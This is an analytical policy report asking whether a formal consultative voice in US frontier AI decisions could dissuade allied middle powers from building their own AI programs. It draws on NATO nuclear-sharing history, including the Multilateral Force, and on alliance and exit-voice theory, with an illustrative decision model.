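# Can a consultative voice in frontier AI decisions dissuade allies from building their own programs?

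## What consultative voice is and why the question arises in frontier AI

A consultative voice is a formal right to hear about a decision before it is made and to give views on it, without the power to make or block it. Allies of a stronger state, here called the patron, often have this right. The best-known case comes from NATO. In the 1960s its members dropped a plan for a jointly owned fleet with nuclear missiles, the Multilateral Force (MLF), and set up the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), in which members consult on nuclear policy. West Germany and Italy had the industry to build their own nuclear weapons but never did. How much consultation contributed to that is disputed.

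A similar question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of these models, which also affect allied countries. Would those allies be less likely to build advanced AI themselves if they had a formal right to be heard?

This report asks whether the right to be heard, by itself, affects a government's decision to start, expand or drop an independent program. An independent program is a state-backed effort to develop advanced AI that does not need another state's permission. The effect of being heard is hard to isolate because a government that gets a seat on a committee usually also gets protection, technology or money from its patron, and any of those could change its decision.

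### Who makes the decisions

A company makes a frontier model by running an enormous body of data through thousands of specialized chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Most of the chips are in the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5. The fifty top-ranked models in mid-2026 all came from the United States and China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

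In the United States, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide what to train, when to release it and to whom. The US government has no regular part in the decision to train and only a modest part in release. An order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 lets developers submit their most capable models for a security review before release. The White House cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order contains no mandatory licensing, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Developers may also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

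The government has much more power over foreign access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models for some weeks. It has since lifted the restrictions, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that the department can reimpose them when it sees fit.

To have a voice in frontier AI decisions, allies would have to reach both the US government and the companies that train the models. If Washington promised to consult them about export controls, they would still learn nothing about a training run that a company starts on its own authority.

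### The AI middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Here the term means an economically advanced or regionally important state other than the United States and China. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht suggests the G20 minus those two as a shorthand. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some weight as a market or a regulator. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases, since the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both train general-purpose models but fall short of the frontier by estimated computing power. Of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and the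 others must govern models made by companies they cannot license or tax.

The question concerns middle powers that are American allies, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia and most EU members. They differ a good deal in how much attention they can already command. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) advises governments to look for leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain. The Netherlands already has such leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines on which advanced chip production depends. This gives Washington reason to listen to the Dutch government, whether or not the Dutch have a formal right to be heard.

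### The nuclear background

Extended deterrence is a patron's threat to use its own nuclear weapons against a state that attacks its ally. The United States gives such a guarantee to NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but an ally cannot be sure that the patron would risk its own cities for someone else's. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The United States has also kept nuclear weapons on allied soil since the 1950s, guarded by American personnel. Pilots from host countries such as Germany and Italy train to fly some of these weapons to their targets. A host can refuse to take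 part in a strike, but it cannot launch one because only the US president can release the weapons.

### A ladder of participation

An ally's part in a patron's decisions can range from a phone call to a share of the hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier models, which is the most ambitious AI proposal that includes the patron. The table orders the possibilities from least to most power for the ally. Several AI entries are plans or loose matches because few real arrangements exist.

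| Rung | What the ally gets | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | News of a decision | A US envoy tells President de Gaulle about the coming blockade of Cuba, October 1962 | Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission under the EU's AI Act |
| Consultation | A chance to give views beforehand | NATO's Athens guidelines of 1962: consultation before nuclear use, if time allows | The US–EU technology dialogue under negotiation in July 2026 |
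| Joint planning | A regular part in working out policy | The NPG | A joint British–American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Veto | A right to block | Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–63, which needed a British and an American key | The EU's power to keep a model off its own market |
| Co-ownership | A share in the capability | The MLF, which never sailed | Belfield's proposed partnership |
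| Independent control | A capability of its own | France's nuclear force, after a first test in 1960 | The frontier lab that European countries announced in December 2026 |

The Cuban example shows the difference between consulting an ally and informing one. According to the envoy, Dean Acheson, de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform, and Acheson answered that he had come to inform. De Gaulle backed President Kennedy anyway, but Kennedy had already decided, so nothing de Gaulle said in that meeting could have influenced the decision. Here, a consultative voice covers consultation and joint planning, which are more than notification but less than a veto.

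Joint planning is harder to rank. Allies who help write guidelines for nuclear use may shape a later decision more than an ally who gets a call during the crisis, even though neither could stop the president. Rights on paper also differ from rights in practice. Britain could keep the Thor missiles on the ground by withholding its physical key, but a duty to consult has no such mechanism to enforce it.

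The AI column has little in its middle rows. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, but it was a third country's model, and the exercise gave Britain no part in an American decision. The EU's veto covers only sales in Europe. A developer whose model the Commission shuts out of the European market can still sell it everywhere else and train the next one.

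### Voice and access

An ally can have either a say in decisions about AI or access to it without the other. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy recounts, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign users. The partners had access, or the promise of it, but no say over how long it would last.

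The EU was closer to the opposite position at the start of July. It had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue that was expected to cover frontier models. According to Axios, it had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI but not Mythos. The United Arab Emirates has a great deal of access. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, still told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling such technologies, rather than simply having the controls imposed on them.

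The difference matters for what could dissuade an ally. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in February, several months before the cutoff, that many countries developing AI are hedging against the chance that Washington will change the rules or restrict access. A government with that worry may care little for a seat on a committee unless the seat makes a cutoff less likely or less sudden. It might care a great deal about having a copy of the weights in a data center on its own soil, even though the copy would give it no say in decisions. If a patron offers both at once and the ally then does not build its own program, we cannot tell which offer dissuaded it.

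### What "building their own" can mean

By mid-2026, CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China included 184 projects in 67 countries (CNAS, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Most are data centers and other infrastructure. Only about a third are models (CNAS, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*), and those vary greatly in ambition.

The cheapest option is to fine-tune a model whose developer has published the weights, which means training it further on local language and data. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at single-digit millions of dollars per model. Of the 25 projects in the index that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. A country can keep running its copy whatever the US government decides, but it has to wait for a foreign developer to publish a better one.

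A more expensive option is to have a domestic company or institute train a model from scratch. The index listed 21 such projects in June 2026. South Korea has gone further with this than most. In its national model project, which began in June 2025, company-led teams compete to match at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. One contestant, SK Telecom, trained a model with 519 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which it obtained itself. For the next stage, the government promised the three remaining teams computing time worth around 120 billion won, according to An Se-jun (2026) in *iNews24* (in Korean).

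Models of this kind are useful without being close to the frontier. About two-thirds of those in the index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model beat one of Meta's models on that task.

Other programs aim for the frontier or somewhere near it. South Korea plans to start one in March 2027, alongside its existing competition. The government would put in 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and hopes to compete with the leading Chinese open models, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). In Europe, the French presidency announced a joint public-private initiative on December 2, 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The initiative's research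 lab will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

These sums are large for governments but small by the standards of frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, costing $3 billion to $5 billion, as the standard unit of frontier computing in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion, on a cluster worth more than $20 billion. South Korea's chips will be newer than most of those in use today, so a simple count understates their computing power, but the gap is still wide.

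The Korean case also shows why the outcome should not be treated as a yes or no. At the end of September 2026, the government was reviewing whether to go ahead with the final evaluation in its national competition. Within a week, it had announced the frontier project and said the competition would continue with a shift toward industrial uses. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found it unclear how the government would divide the work between the two. An ally can scale back one program while starting a bigger one, and a study that recorded only whether South Korea has a program would miss both changes.

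None of this is fully independent. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a computing project outside China that uses no American technology. Almost no program would meet a strict definition of independence. A workable definition is that the ally needs nobody's permission to train, release and run its models once it has the chips, even though the United States could still refuse to sell it more.

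### Whether allied restraint is worth wanting

One reason a patron may prefer that allies not build their own programs is that it fears a race. Developers who think a rival is about to overtake them have less patience for safety testing, and each new program near the frontier is another rival. Belfield raises a related worry about national projects, which is that other states may fear a government with advanced AI will use it against them. Both arguments apply best to programs close to the lead. An American company seems unlikely to cut its tests short because of a Korean model that aims to catch up with Chinese ones.

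The security of weights is a more concrete concern, since whoever steals the weights has the model. Leicht observes that a US government expecting a military contest with China will want to guard its models against espionage and data center breaches in third countries. Every allied lab at the frontier would be one more place to break into. Such a lab might also publish its weights. SK Telecom did this with its model, which is unremarkable at that level of capability, but doing the same at the frontier would undo any limits that American companies had placed on their own models. Shared safety rules are also easier to agree on when fewer governments and companies have to sign them.

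Allies may also duplicate each other's systems, as Europe did when it spent heavily on the satellite navigation system Galileo although its closest ally already ran GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the decision to the mere possibility that the United States would deny the signal in a crisis, and they advise producer states to study the episode if they want to avoid a wasteful scramble in AI.

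The US government, however, has not been asking its allies to hold back. Axios reported that Trump was criticizing Europe for its weak AI industry in the summer of 2026, while his administration restricted Europe's access to American models. CNAS recommends that Washington help partners build up their AI with American technology, arguing that no country will accept complete dependence. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the United States spent decades trying to stop its allies from building nuclear weapons.

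Others favor more independent programs. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can withhold the best versions, copy sensitive data or cut off service. If they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries pool chips, researchers and data in a joint program modeled on the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. They add that having their own frontier models would give these countries leverage in later negotiations over AI. On this view, a consultative voice that persuaded allies not to build would leave them worse off, because they would give up the leverage that makes others listen to them.

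Abecassis and colleagues are advocating a project, and others dispute their claim that it could reach the frontier. Chatham House holds that no middle power can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, calls AI independence unattainable and recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It argues that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together. If the pessimists are right, many allies will stay away from the frontier because they lack money and chips, whatever consultation rights they have, and it would be a mistake to credit a consultative voice with their restraint.

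## How a voice could change an ally's decision to build

A consultative voice can dissuade an ally from building its own program only if the ally is able to build one and being heard weakens one of its reasons for doing so. Research on alliances points to three such reasons. The ally may fear abandonment, in which the patron fails to provide protection or access when the ally needs it. It may fear entrapment, in which the patron's decision draws it into a conflict or some other harm. Or it may want the status of having its own capability.

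### The alliance dilemma

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that easing one of the two fears tends to worsen the other. If a state gives its ally little support, the ally may refuse to help when the state needs it. If it gives firm support, the ally may grow more aggressive and drag it into a war. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, saw that Britain's increasingly close ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

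The dilemma is lopsided when one ally is much stronger. Snyder observed that NATO's European members depended heavily on the United States for their defense, while the United States did not depend on them in the same way. A patron in that position has a reason to keep its commitment weak and ambiguous, because this gives it more bargaining power over the ally. But a vague commitment does less to deter the adversary.

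### What consultation can do about each motive

Fear of abandonment is the hardest of these motives for a consultative voice to address. *Absolute Alliances* (Rapp-Hooper, 2015) follows Snyder's later work in splitting this fear into two parts: how likely the ally thinks the patron is to defect, and how much the ally would lose. Both can be high under a nuclear guarantee, because the treaty seldom specifies when the patron would fight and the ally holds none of the weapons.

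A seat on a committee changes none of this, but Rapp-Hooper argues that it can still reassure an ally because the patron can use the meetings to explain its existing plans. On this account, information flows one way and the patron adjusts nothing. The rival hypothesis is that allies consult to adapt their policies to each other and share the burden. Rapp-Hooper compared the two explanations in NATO and the US–Japan alliance, with the US–Thailand alliance as a contrast, and found more support for one-way information. But the comparison concerns why patrons set up consultation, so it leaves open whether briefings reassure allies.

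One-way information can reassure an ally only if its fears are worse than the facts. Suppose US officials explained to an ally how they decide on AI export controls. The ally might learn that a cutoff was less likely than it had thought. Or it might learn that nobody in Washington had thought much about its needs. So consultation reduces the fear of abandonment only if it makes the patron's promise more credible, either because the ally learns something reassuring or because the patron binds itself.

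Consultation can do more about an ally's fear of entrapment, because the ally is worried about what the patron will decide and can try to change that decision before it is made. Sukin argues in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that weak allies may also fear a patron who is too willing to fight on their behalf, although scholars have usually assumed that they mainly fear abandonment. The fighting would probably take place on or near the ally's territory, and the patron might escalate to impress other allies.

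Britain had this worry in 1954, when it turned down an American call to intervene jointly in Indochina, partly for fear of a global war. The same worry came up in the British debate over whether to build thermonuclear weapons, when Lord Salisbury, a cabinet member, was concerned that without them Britain could not restrain "impatient elements in Washington". Britain wanted the weapon partly to get a hearing, which suggests that a reliable hearing might have weakened the case for building it. Some case would have remained, because Britain also wanted some independence from the United States.

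Sukin sees two limits on how far consultation can ease this fear. The more a device would bind the patron, the more likely the patron is to refuse it, and a nuclear crisis may leave no time to consult anyone. Easing the fear of abandonment can also raise the risk of escalation, because patrons make their promises credible by stationing troops and weapons near the adversary. Reassuring an ally about one fear can therefore make the other worse, which is Snyder's dilemma from the weaker ally's point of view.

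A voice can more easily give an ally status, at least in part. Senator Henry Jackson, who led Senate hearings on NATO in the 1960s, thought that a big power skilled in consultation could "take the sting out of its bigness". In *The Weaker Voice in Asymmetric Alliances*, a doctoral thesis on why weak states leave their protectors, Leva argues that such states often want autonomy and regional standing as well as safety. Egypt ended its alliance with Britain in 1951 to gain independence, while Iraq renewed its own in 1955 on terms that improved its regional standing. Being consulted by the patron gives an ally some of that standing. It probably gives less when every other ally is consulted too, and it may not satisfy a government that compares itself with Britain or France.

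### Exit and voice

The idea that having a say can substitute for leaving comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Parents who dislike a public school can move their child to a private one or complain to the school board. If complaining works, they have less reason to switch schools.

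*Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship 2018) uses "exit" for any step an ally takes to depend less on its patron by pursuing outside options, such as building nuclear weapons. An independent AI program would also count, even if the ally stayed in the alliance. By Hirschman's reasoning, an ally has less need to build either if it can persuade its patron to change its decisions.

Leva applies this to formal alliances and argues that a weaker ally is more likely to leave when its voice is ineffective. Of 28 defense pacts between a strong and a weak state that were abrogated between 1815 and 1989, the weaker side broke 13 and the stronger side broke 5, while it is unclear which side broke the other 10. Leva borrows a demanding test of effectiveness from the political scientist Joseph Grieco. The weaker partner's views must reliably have a "material impact" on what the alliance does, so a right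 to speak is not enough. These cases are not direct evidence about whether allies would build their own programs, because a state can leave an alliance without replacing what it loses. New Zealand, for example, broke with the United States over nuclear policy in the 1980s and did not build a bomb.

Voice may depend on the threat of exit for its force, which is a problem for treating it as a replacement for exit. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a government, which adapts easily to an ally and a patron. The patron has taken something from the ally, such as a say over a decision, that each of them values at 1. The ally can accept the loss, exit by building its own program, or use its voice by complaining. If it complains, the patron either gives back what it took or ignores the complaint.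 If the patron ignores the complaint, the ally chooses whether to build or stay.

Suppose a patron has taken something worth 1 to it from an ally. Complaining lowers the ally's payoff by 0.2, building its own program is worth 0.3 to the ally, and the ally's continued loyalty is worth 1.5 to the patron. If the patron ignores a complaint, the ally builds and the patron keeps only the 1. The patron therefore gives way, because keeping the ally's loyalty is worth 1.5. Now suppose instead that building would leave the ally worse off than accepting its loss. The patron can then ignore any complaint and keep both what it took and the ally's loyalty, for a total of 2.5. The ally foresees this and doesn't complain. The patron listens only if the ally could credibly build and the patron values the ally's loyalty more than what it took.

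If this is right, an ally that gave up all means of building frontier AI in return for a consultative voice would soon find that the voice was worth little. It would do better to hedge by accepting the consultative role and keeping its laboratories. Consultation might then persuade allies to stop short of a full program, but not to give up the option of building one.

*Taking Voice Seriously* disputes the view that voice is powerless without exit. It criticizes Clark and colleagues for assuming that people have already solved the problem of organizing themselves. People who cannot leave have more reason to organize, and a government that needs their support may have to listen. Allies with no prospect of building their own programs could likewise press their patron together, and might get further than any of them would alone.

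Sperling and Webber (2019), in *Trump's foreign policy and NATO*, argue that NATO's permanent institutions make it easier for a member to complain and harder to leave. They had in mind the United States, which they considered the only member able to gain from leaving. They also found that the Trump administration gave up young agreements, such as the Paris climate accord, more easily than old institutions. A new forum for consulting allies about AI would start without the habits and staff that have kept NATO's members talking.

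### A simple decision rule

The following rule is this report's own illustration, and all the numbers are invented. An ally builds if

q(aV + ekH + S) > C

The left side is the expected benefit of a program, and the right side is its cost. The ally gets the benefit only if the program succeeds, but pays the cost either way.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the start | With consultation | Access less secure |
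|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the program succeeds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a | Chance of losing protection or access | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| V | Value of that protection or access | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| e | Chance of a harmful decision by the patron | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | Harm from such a decision | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| k | Share of the harm that an own program would avert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
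| S | Extra status from an own program | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Cost of the program | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | Expected benefit | 9 | 7.35 | 13.35 |
| | Decision | Build | Do not build | Build |

At the start, abandonment contributes 20 to the sum in brackets, entrapment 5 and status 5. Multiplying the total of 30 by the 0.3 chance of success gives an expected benefit of 9. This is more than the cost of 8, so the ally builds. Consultation then halves the chance of a harmful decision and cuts the extra status from 5 to 2, since the ally already gets some standing from its seat. The expected benefit falls to 7.35, and the ally does not build. If the patron then becomes less reliable and the chance of losing access doubles, the expected benefit rises to 13.35 and the ally builds, even though it is still consulted.

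In this example, consultation reduces the expected benefit of building by only 1.65, so it changes an ally's decision only if the program would cost between 7.35 and 9. At a cost of 7, the ally would build with or without a seat, and at 10 it would not build in either case. Even with consultation in place, building becomes worthwhile again if the chance of losing access rises from 20 percent to a little over 22 percent. Above about 27 percent, the ally would build even if consultation completely removed its worries about entrapment and status.

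In this example, the ally changes its decision only if the seat brings both status and influence. With status alone the expected benefit would be 8.1, and with influence alone it would be 8.25, so the ally would build in either case. Consultation would matter more with some other numbers. For an ally that trusts its patron's protection but fears its recklessness, *a* would be low and *e* would be high, and being heard might then matter more than anything else on offer.

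An independent program may avert only a small share k of the harm from a patron's decisions. A country with its own bomb may still suffer from a war that its patron starts next door. An ally with its own frontier model would have some protection if an American company released a dangerous one. It could, for instance, use its model to look for weaknesses in its computer networks, but it could not undo the release. When k is small, fear of the patron's decisions is a weak reason to build, so consultation that calms the fear does little to prevent building.

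The rule also treats the ally as a single decision-maker who judges risks by their average outcome and either builds or doesn't, but a real government can hedge, and its ministries may disagree. It assumes that a successful program fully replaces lost protection or access. It keeps the terms separate, although a more credible guarantee might lower a and raise e, as Sukin's argument implies. It leaves out the patron's reaction to a program, which could be a sanction or a better offer.

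### How consultation could fail or backfire

The simplest way consultation can fail is by being cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. A patron that is free to ignore its allies can listen to them and then do what it had planned. An ally that expects this will not lower its estimate of e, and it will gain little status from a seat that everyone knows carries no influence. A veto would bind the patron, but patrons rarely grant one, and a patron that needs an ally's permission to act may look less certain to act at all.

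Consultation can also make an ally more likely to build, by showing it how little influence it has. Before it joins, a government may assume that the patron takes its interests into account, and a few years of meetings can show it otherwise. An ally with the same starting numbers as before but a program that would cost 9.5 does not build without consultation, since the expected benefit is 9. Suppose it then joins a committee that gives it no standing, finds that the patron listens to no one, and raises its estimate of the chance of a harmful decision from 10 to 15 percent. The expected benefit is now 9.75, so the ally builds.

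Leva gives a reason to expect this kind of disappointment. A large state deals with many others and gives each small state only occasional attention, while the small state watches the large one closely. The two may leave the same meeting with different ideas of how much it mattered.

Another danger is that consultation teaches allies skills they could use to build their own programs. The United States took this danger seriously in the early Cold War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept American officials from discussing with allies how nuclear weapons might be used, and Rapp-Hooper links this to a wider policy of "nuclear exclusion", meant to keep other countries, including allies, from building their own. Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that NATO could plan and train. In the worked example, consultation lowers the benefit of a program to 7.35, below its cost of 8. But if the ally's officials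 learned enough from consultation to cut the cost to 7, the ally would build.

The size of this danger depends on what the parties discuss. An official who helps write guidelines for using nuclear weapons learns little about how to enrich uranium. Consultation about an AI training run could reveal more, since a company might have to explain what it planned to train, on how many chips and by what methods. A patron can keep such details out of the meetings, but its allies would then be able to give less useful advice.

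Finally, consultation may reward allies for threatening to build. Blankenship asks why a patron would reassure its allies when doing so gives up the threat to abandon them, one of its best bargaining tools. He argues that patrons give more reassurance to the allies who could most credibly go elsewhere, such as those with strong armies, the technical means to build a bomb or other possible partners. He tested this with data on American alliances from 1950 to 2010 and with studies of West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain.

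Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that an ally's acquisition of nuclear weapons can itself lead a great power to tighten its commitment to that ally. Great powers that foresee this try to dissuade allies beforehand, threatening sanctions where they can impose them and offering stronger guarantees where they cannot.

If patrons give seats to the allies that seem most likely to build, an ally's best way to get one is to start a program or look as if it might. Giving it a seat may then dissuade that ally but encourage others to copy it. Some of those programs could acquire staff, budgets and domestic supporters, which would make them hard to stop even after the ally got its seat. A patron can avoid this by consulting all its allies from the outset, whether or not they have threatened to build, though much of its effort would then go to allies that were never going to.

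### Why restraint proves little by itself

Suppose ten allies join a consultative body and none of them builds. If nine of them would have lost far more than they gained by building, consultation changed at most one decision. There is a selection problem, because allies who trust their patron and have no wish to build are also the most likely to be content with a consultative role. Historians disagree about whether even West Germany wanted a nuclear bomb or mainly wanted influence.

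The bias can also understate the effect of consultation. If Blankenship is right that patrons reassure the allies most able to leave, a patron may offer consultation mainly to the governments it is most worried about. Some of these will build anyway, so a comparison of consulted and unconsulted allies could make consultation look useless or harmful even if it had dissuaded several of them. Blankenship points out a related difficulty in studying exit. An ally's wish for outside options may depend on how the patron treats it, and the patron may have adjusted its treatment in advance. He therefore measures things that make exit easier, such as latent military and nuclear power. A study of consultation could likewise compare allies that were about equally able to build.

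If an ally builds its own program without complaining first, that does not prove its patron was unwilling to listen. In the game that Clark and colleagues constructed, a player with a very good exit option leaves at once, even when the other side would have given way, because complaining would only waste effort.

The best evidence that a voice dissuades allies would be an ally that cut back an active program, or serious plans for one, after gaining a seat, while its protection, access and costs stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger if the ally revived its plans when the patron stopped consulting it. If abandonment drives these decisions instead, allies should start or expand programs after troop withdrawals and cutoffs, and gaining or losing a seat should make little difference.

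Evidence that consultation gave allies real influence would include decisions that the patron changed after an ally objected, preferably where the patron had something to lose by changing them. Private records are more useful here than speeches, since a government that has accepted a seat has reason to tell its voters that the seat matters. The same records might show an ally losing faith in the committee and turning to its own program. If allies learned how to build through consultation, some of the people who sat in the meetings should turn up in the national program, or its planners should lower their cost estimates. If allies could win a seat by threatening to build, offers should come soon after hints of a program, and allies without a seat should begin to hint at programs of their own.

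If seats went to allies that had already decided against building, the dates would show it. An ally that shelved its plans before being offered a seat cannot have done so because of the seat, unless it expected the offer. The most useful cases would be allies that got seats for reasons unrelated to whether they wanted to build, for example because membership rotated in alphabetical order.

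## From the Multilateral Force to the Nuclear Planning Group

West Germany got its seat on NATO's nuclear committee partly because its allies feared that it might one day want a bomb. They were also doing several other things to stop it from building one, so the effect of the seat is hard to isolate. But few patrons have so openly offered an ally consultation instead of a share in the weapons, and the declassified record is detailed enough to follow what happened almost month by month.

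### Why West Germany wanted a nuclear role

In 1954, when the Western allies agreed to end their occupation of West Germany and bring it into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not produce nuclear weapons. The promise covered only production, so it did not stop West Germany from owning a share in a joint force.

West German interest in such a share grew after 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it was also deploying large numbers of medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. According to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), the alarm led France and West Germany to discuss sharing nuclear weapons. Their talks pushed the United States to make its own offer, and in December 1957 NATO agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe.

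This did not satisfy Bonn for long. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a secret analysis by the State Department's intelligence bureau, describes what West Germany had wanted. Like other Europeans, West Germans doubted that a president would risk American cities for them. Their doubts grew when Washington adopted flexible response, a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Many Europeans took this as a sign that the United States had become reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

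West Germans also had cause to fear what would happen if the president did use nuclear weapons. An exchange of tactical weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, would have devastated their country. The government wanted a say in when and where such weapons might be used but had, in Hughes's words, "very little to say about the matter." Status also mattered, since West Germany was the only member of the alliance's "big four" without a nuclear role, although its officials were careful not to complain about this too loudly.

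As far as American officials could tell, none of this had led to a weapons program. In July 1962 the US embassy in Bonn reported no deliberate intention to start one, though it thought some leaders had the possibility at the back of their minds. In a June 1963 estimate, US intelligence analysts also found no sign of plans for an independent capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. But they warned that large power reactors and a plant to extract plutonium from their spent fuel would bring West Germany to the threshold of such a capability.

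### How the fleet would have worked

The United States told its allies in December 1960 that it intended to create a multilateral force, then took more than two years to decide what the force would consist of. Bombers, submarines and tactical weapons were all possibilities until February 1963, when President Kennedy chose surface ships. American negotiators took to Europe a plan for 25 ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles able to reach the Soviet Union.

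Any NATO member could take part. The participants would own the fleet jointly and split the cost. Sailors from several countries would serve on each ship, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American, would be in charge.

The MLF offered co-ownership but not operational control, because nobody could fire a missile without American consent. Hughes thought Bonn still had good reasons to want it. West Germany already had a part in decisions about the tactical weapons on its soil, under a two-key system. The MLF would have given it an active part in deciding how to use at least a small portion of the alliance's strategic weapons, the long-range ones aimed at the Soviet Union. A joint fleet would also have tied the United States more closely to West Germany's defense.

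Washington wanted the fleet mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more countries could have them within ten years. Kennedy was particularly worried about Germany. He told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one purpose of the MLF was to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own. According to the Wilson Center, he predicted in a message to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that if the plan failed, the Germans would move toward a partly secret arrangement with France or toward an independent effort, "not now but in time."

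The plan did fail, and West Germany never got a bomb by either route. Either something else stopped it or Kennedy had overestimated the danger.

### Why the fleet never sailed

Eight countries began working out the details in Paris in October 1963 and soon got stuck on legal, political and technical problems. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted an agreement by the end of 1964, but he told his officials not to force the project on anyone.

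Britain had backed the idea in 1962, hoping to bind the United States to Europe and to offset French influence. But it disliked the switch to surface ships and was uneasy about giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. A new Labour government proposed its own plan, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. Britain would contribute most of its nuclear bombers and its Polaris submarines, the United States would match the submarines, and the non-nuclear allies would get a smaller jointly crewed element. Johnson concluded that no version would be acceptable to both West Germany and Britain. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defense minister, said the British plan had stopped the Multilateral Force before either fleet existed.

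France objected because the MLF would strengthen American leadership in NATO and draw Bonn toward Washington. In the autumn of 1964, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer, suggested that the United States and West Germany might go ahead by themselves. Johnson warned him not to try. According to Alberque, Erhard had unwittingly strengthened the political case against the MLF. The other allies' reactions to the plan, and to his pursuit of nuclear weapons, ranged from private doubts to open hostility.

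The Soviet Union shared this suspicion, but more strongly. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted in 1963 that West Germany would first get the fleet's members to decide by majority instead of unanimity, which would remove the American veto. Gromyko told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a non-proliferation treaty if the United States dropped the MLF. Washington wanted both, but it was becoming clear that it would have to choose.

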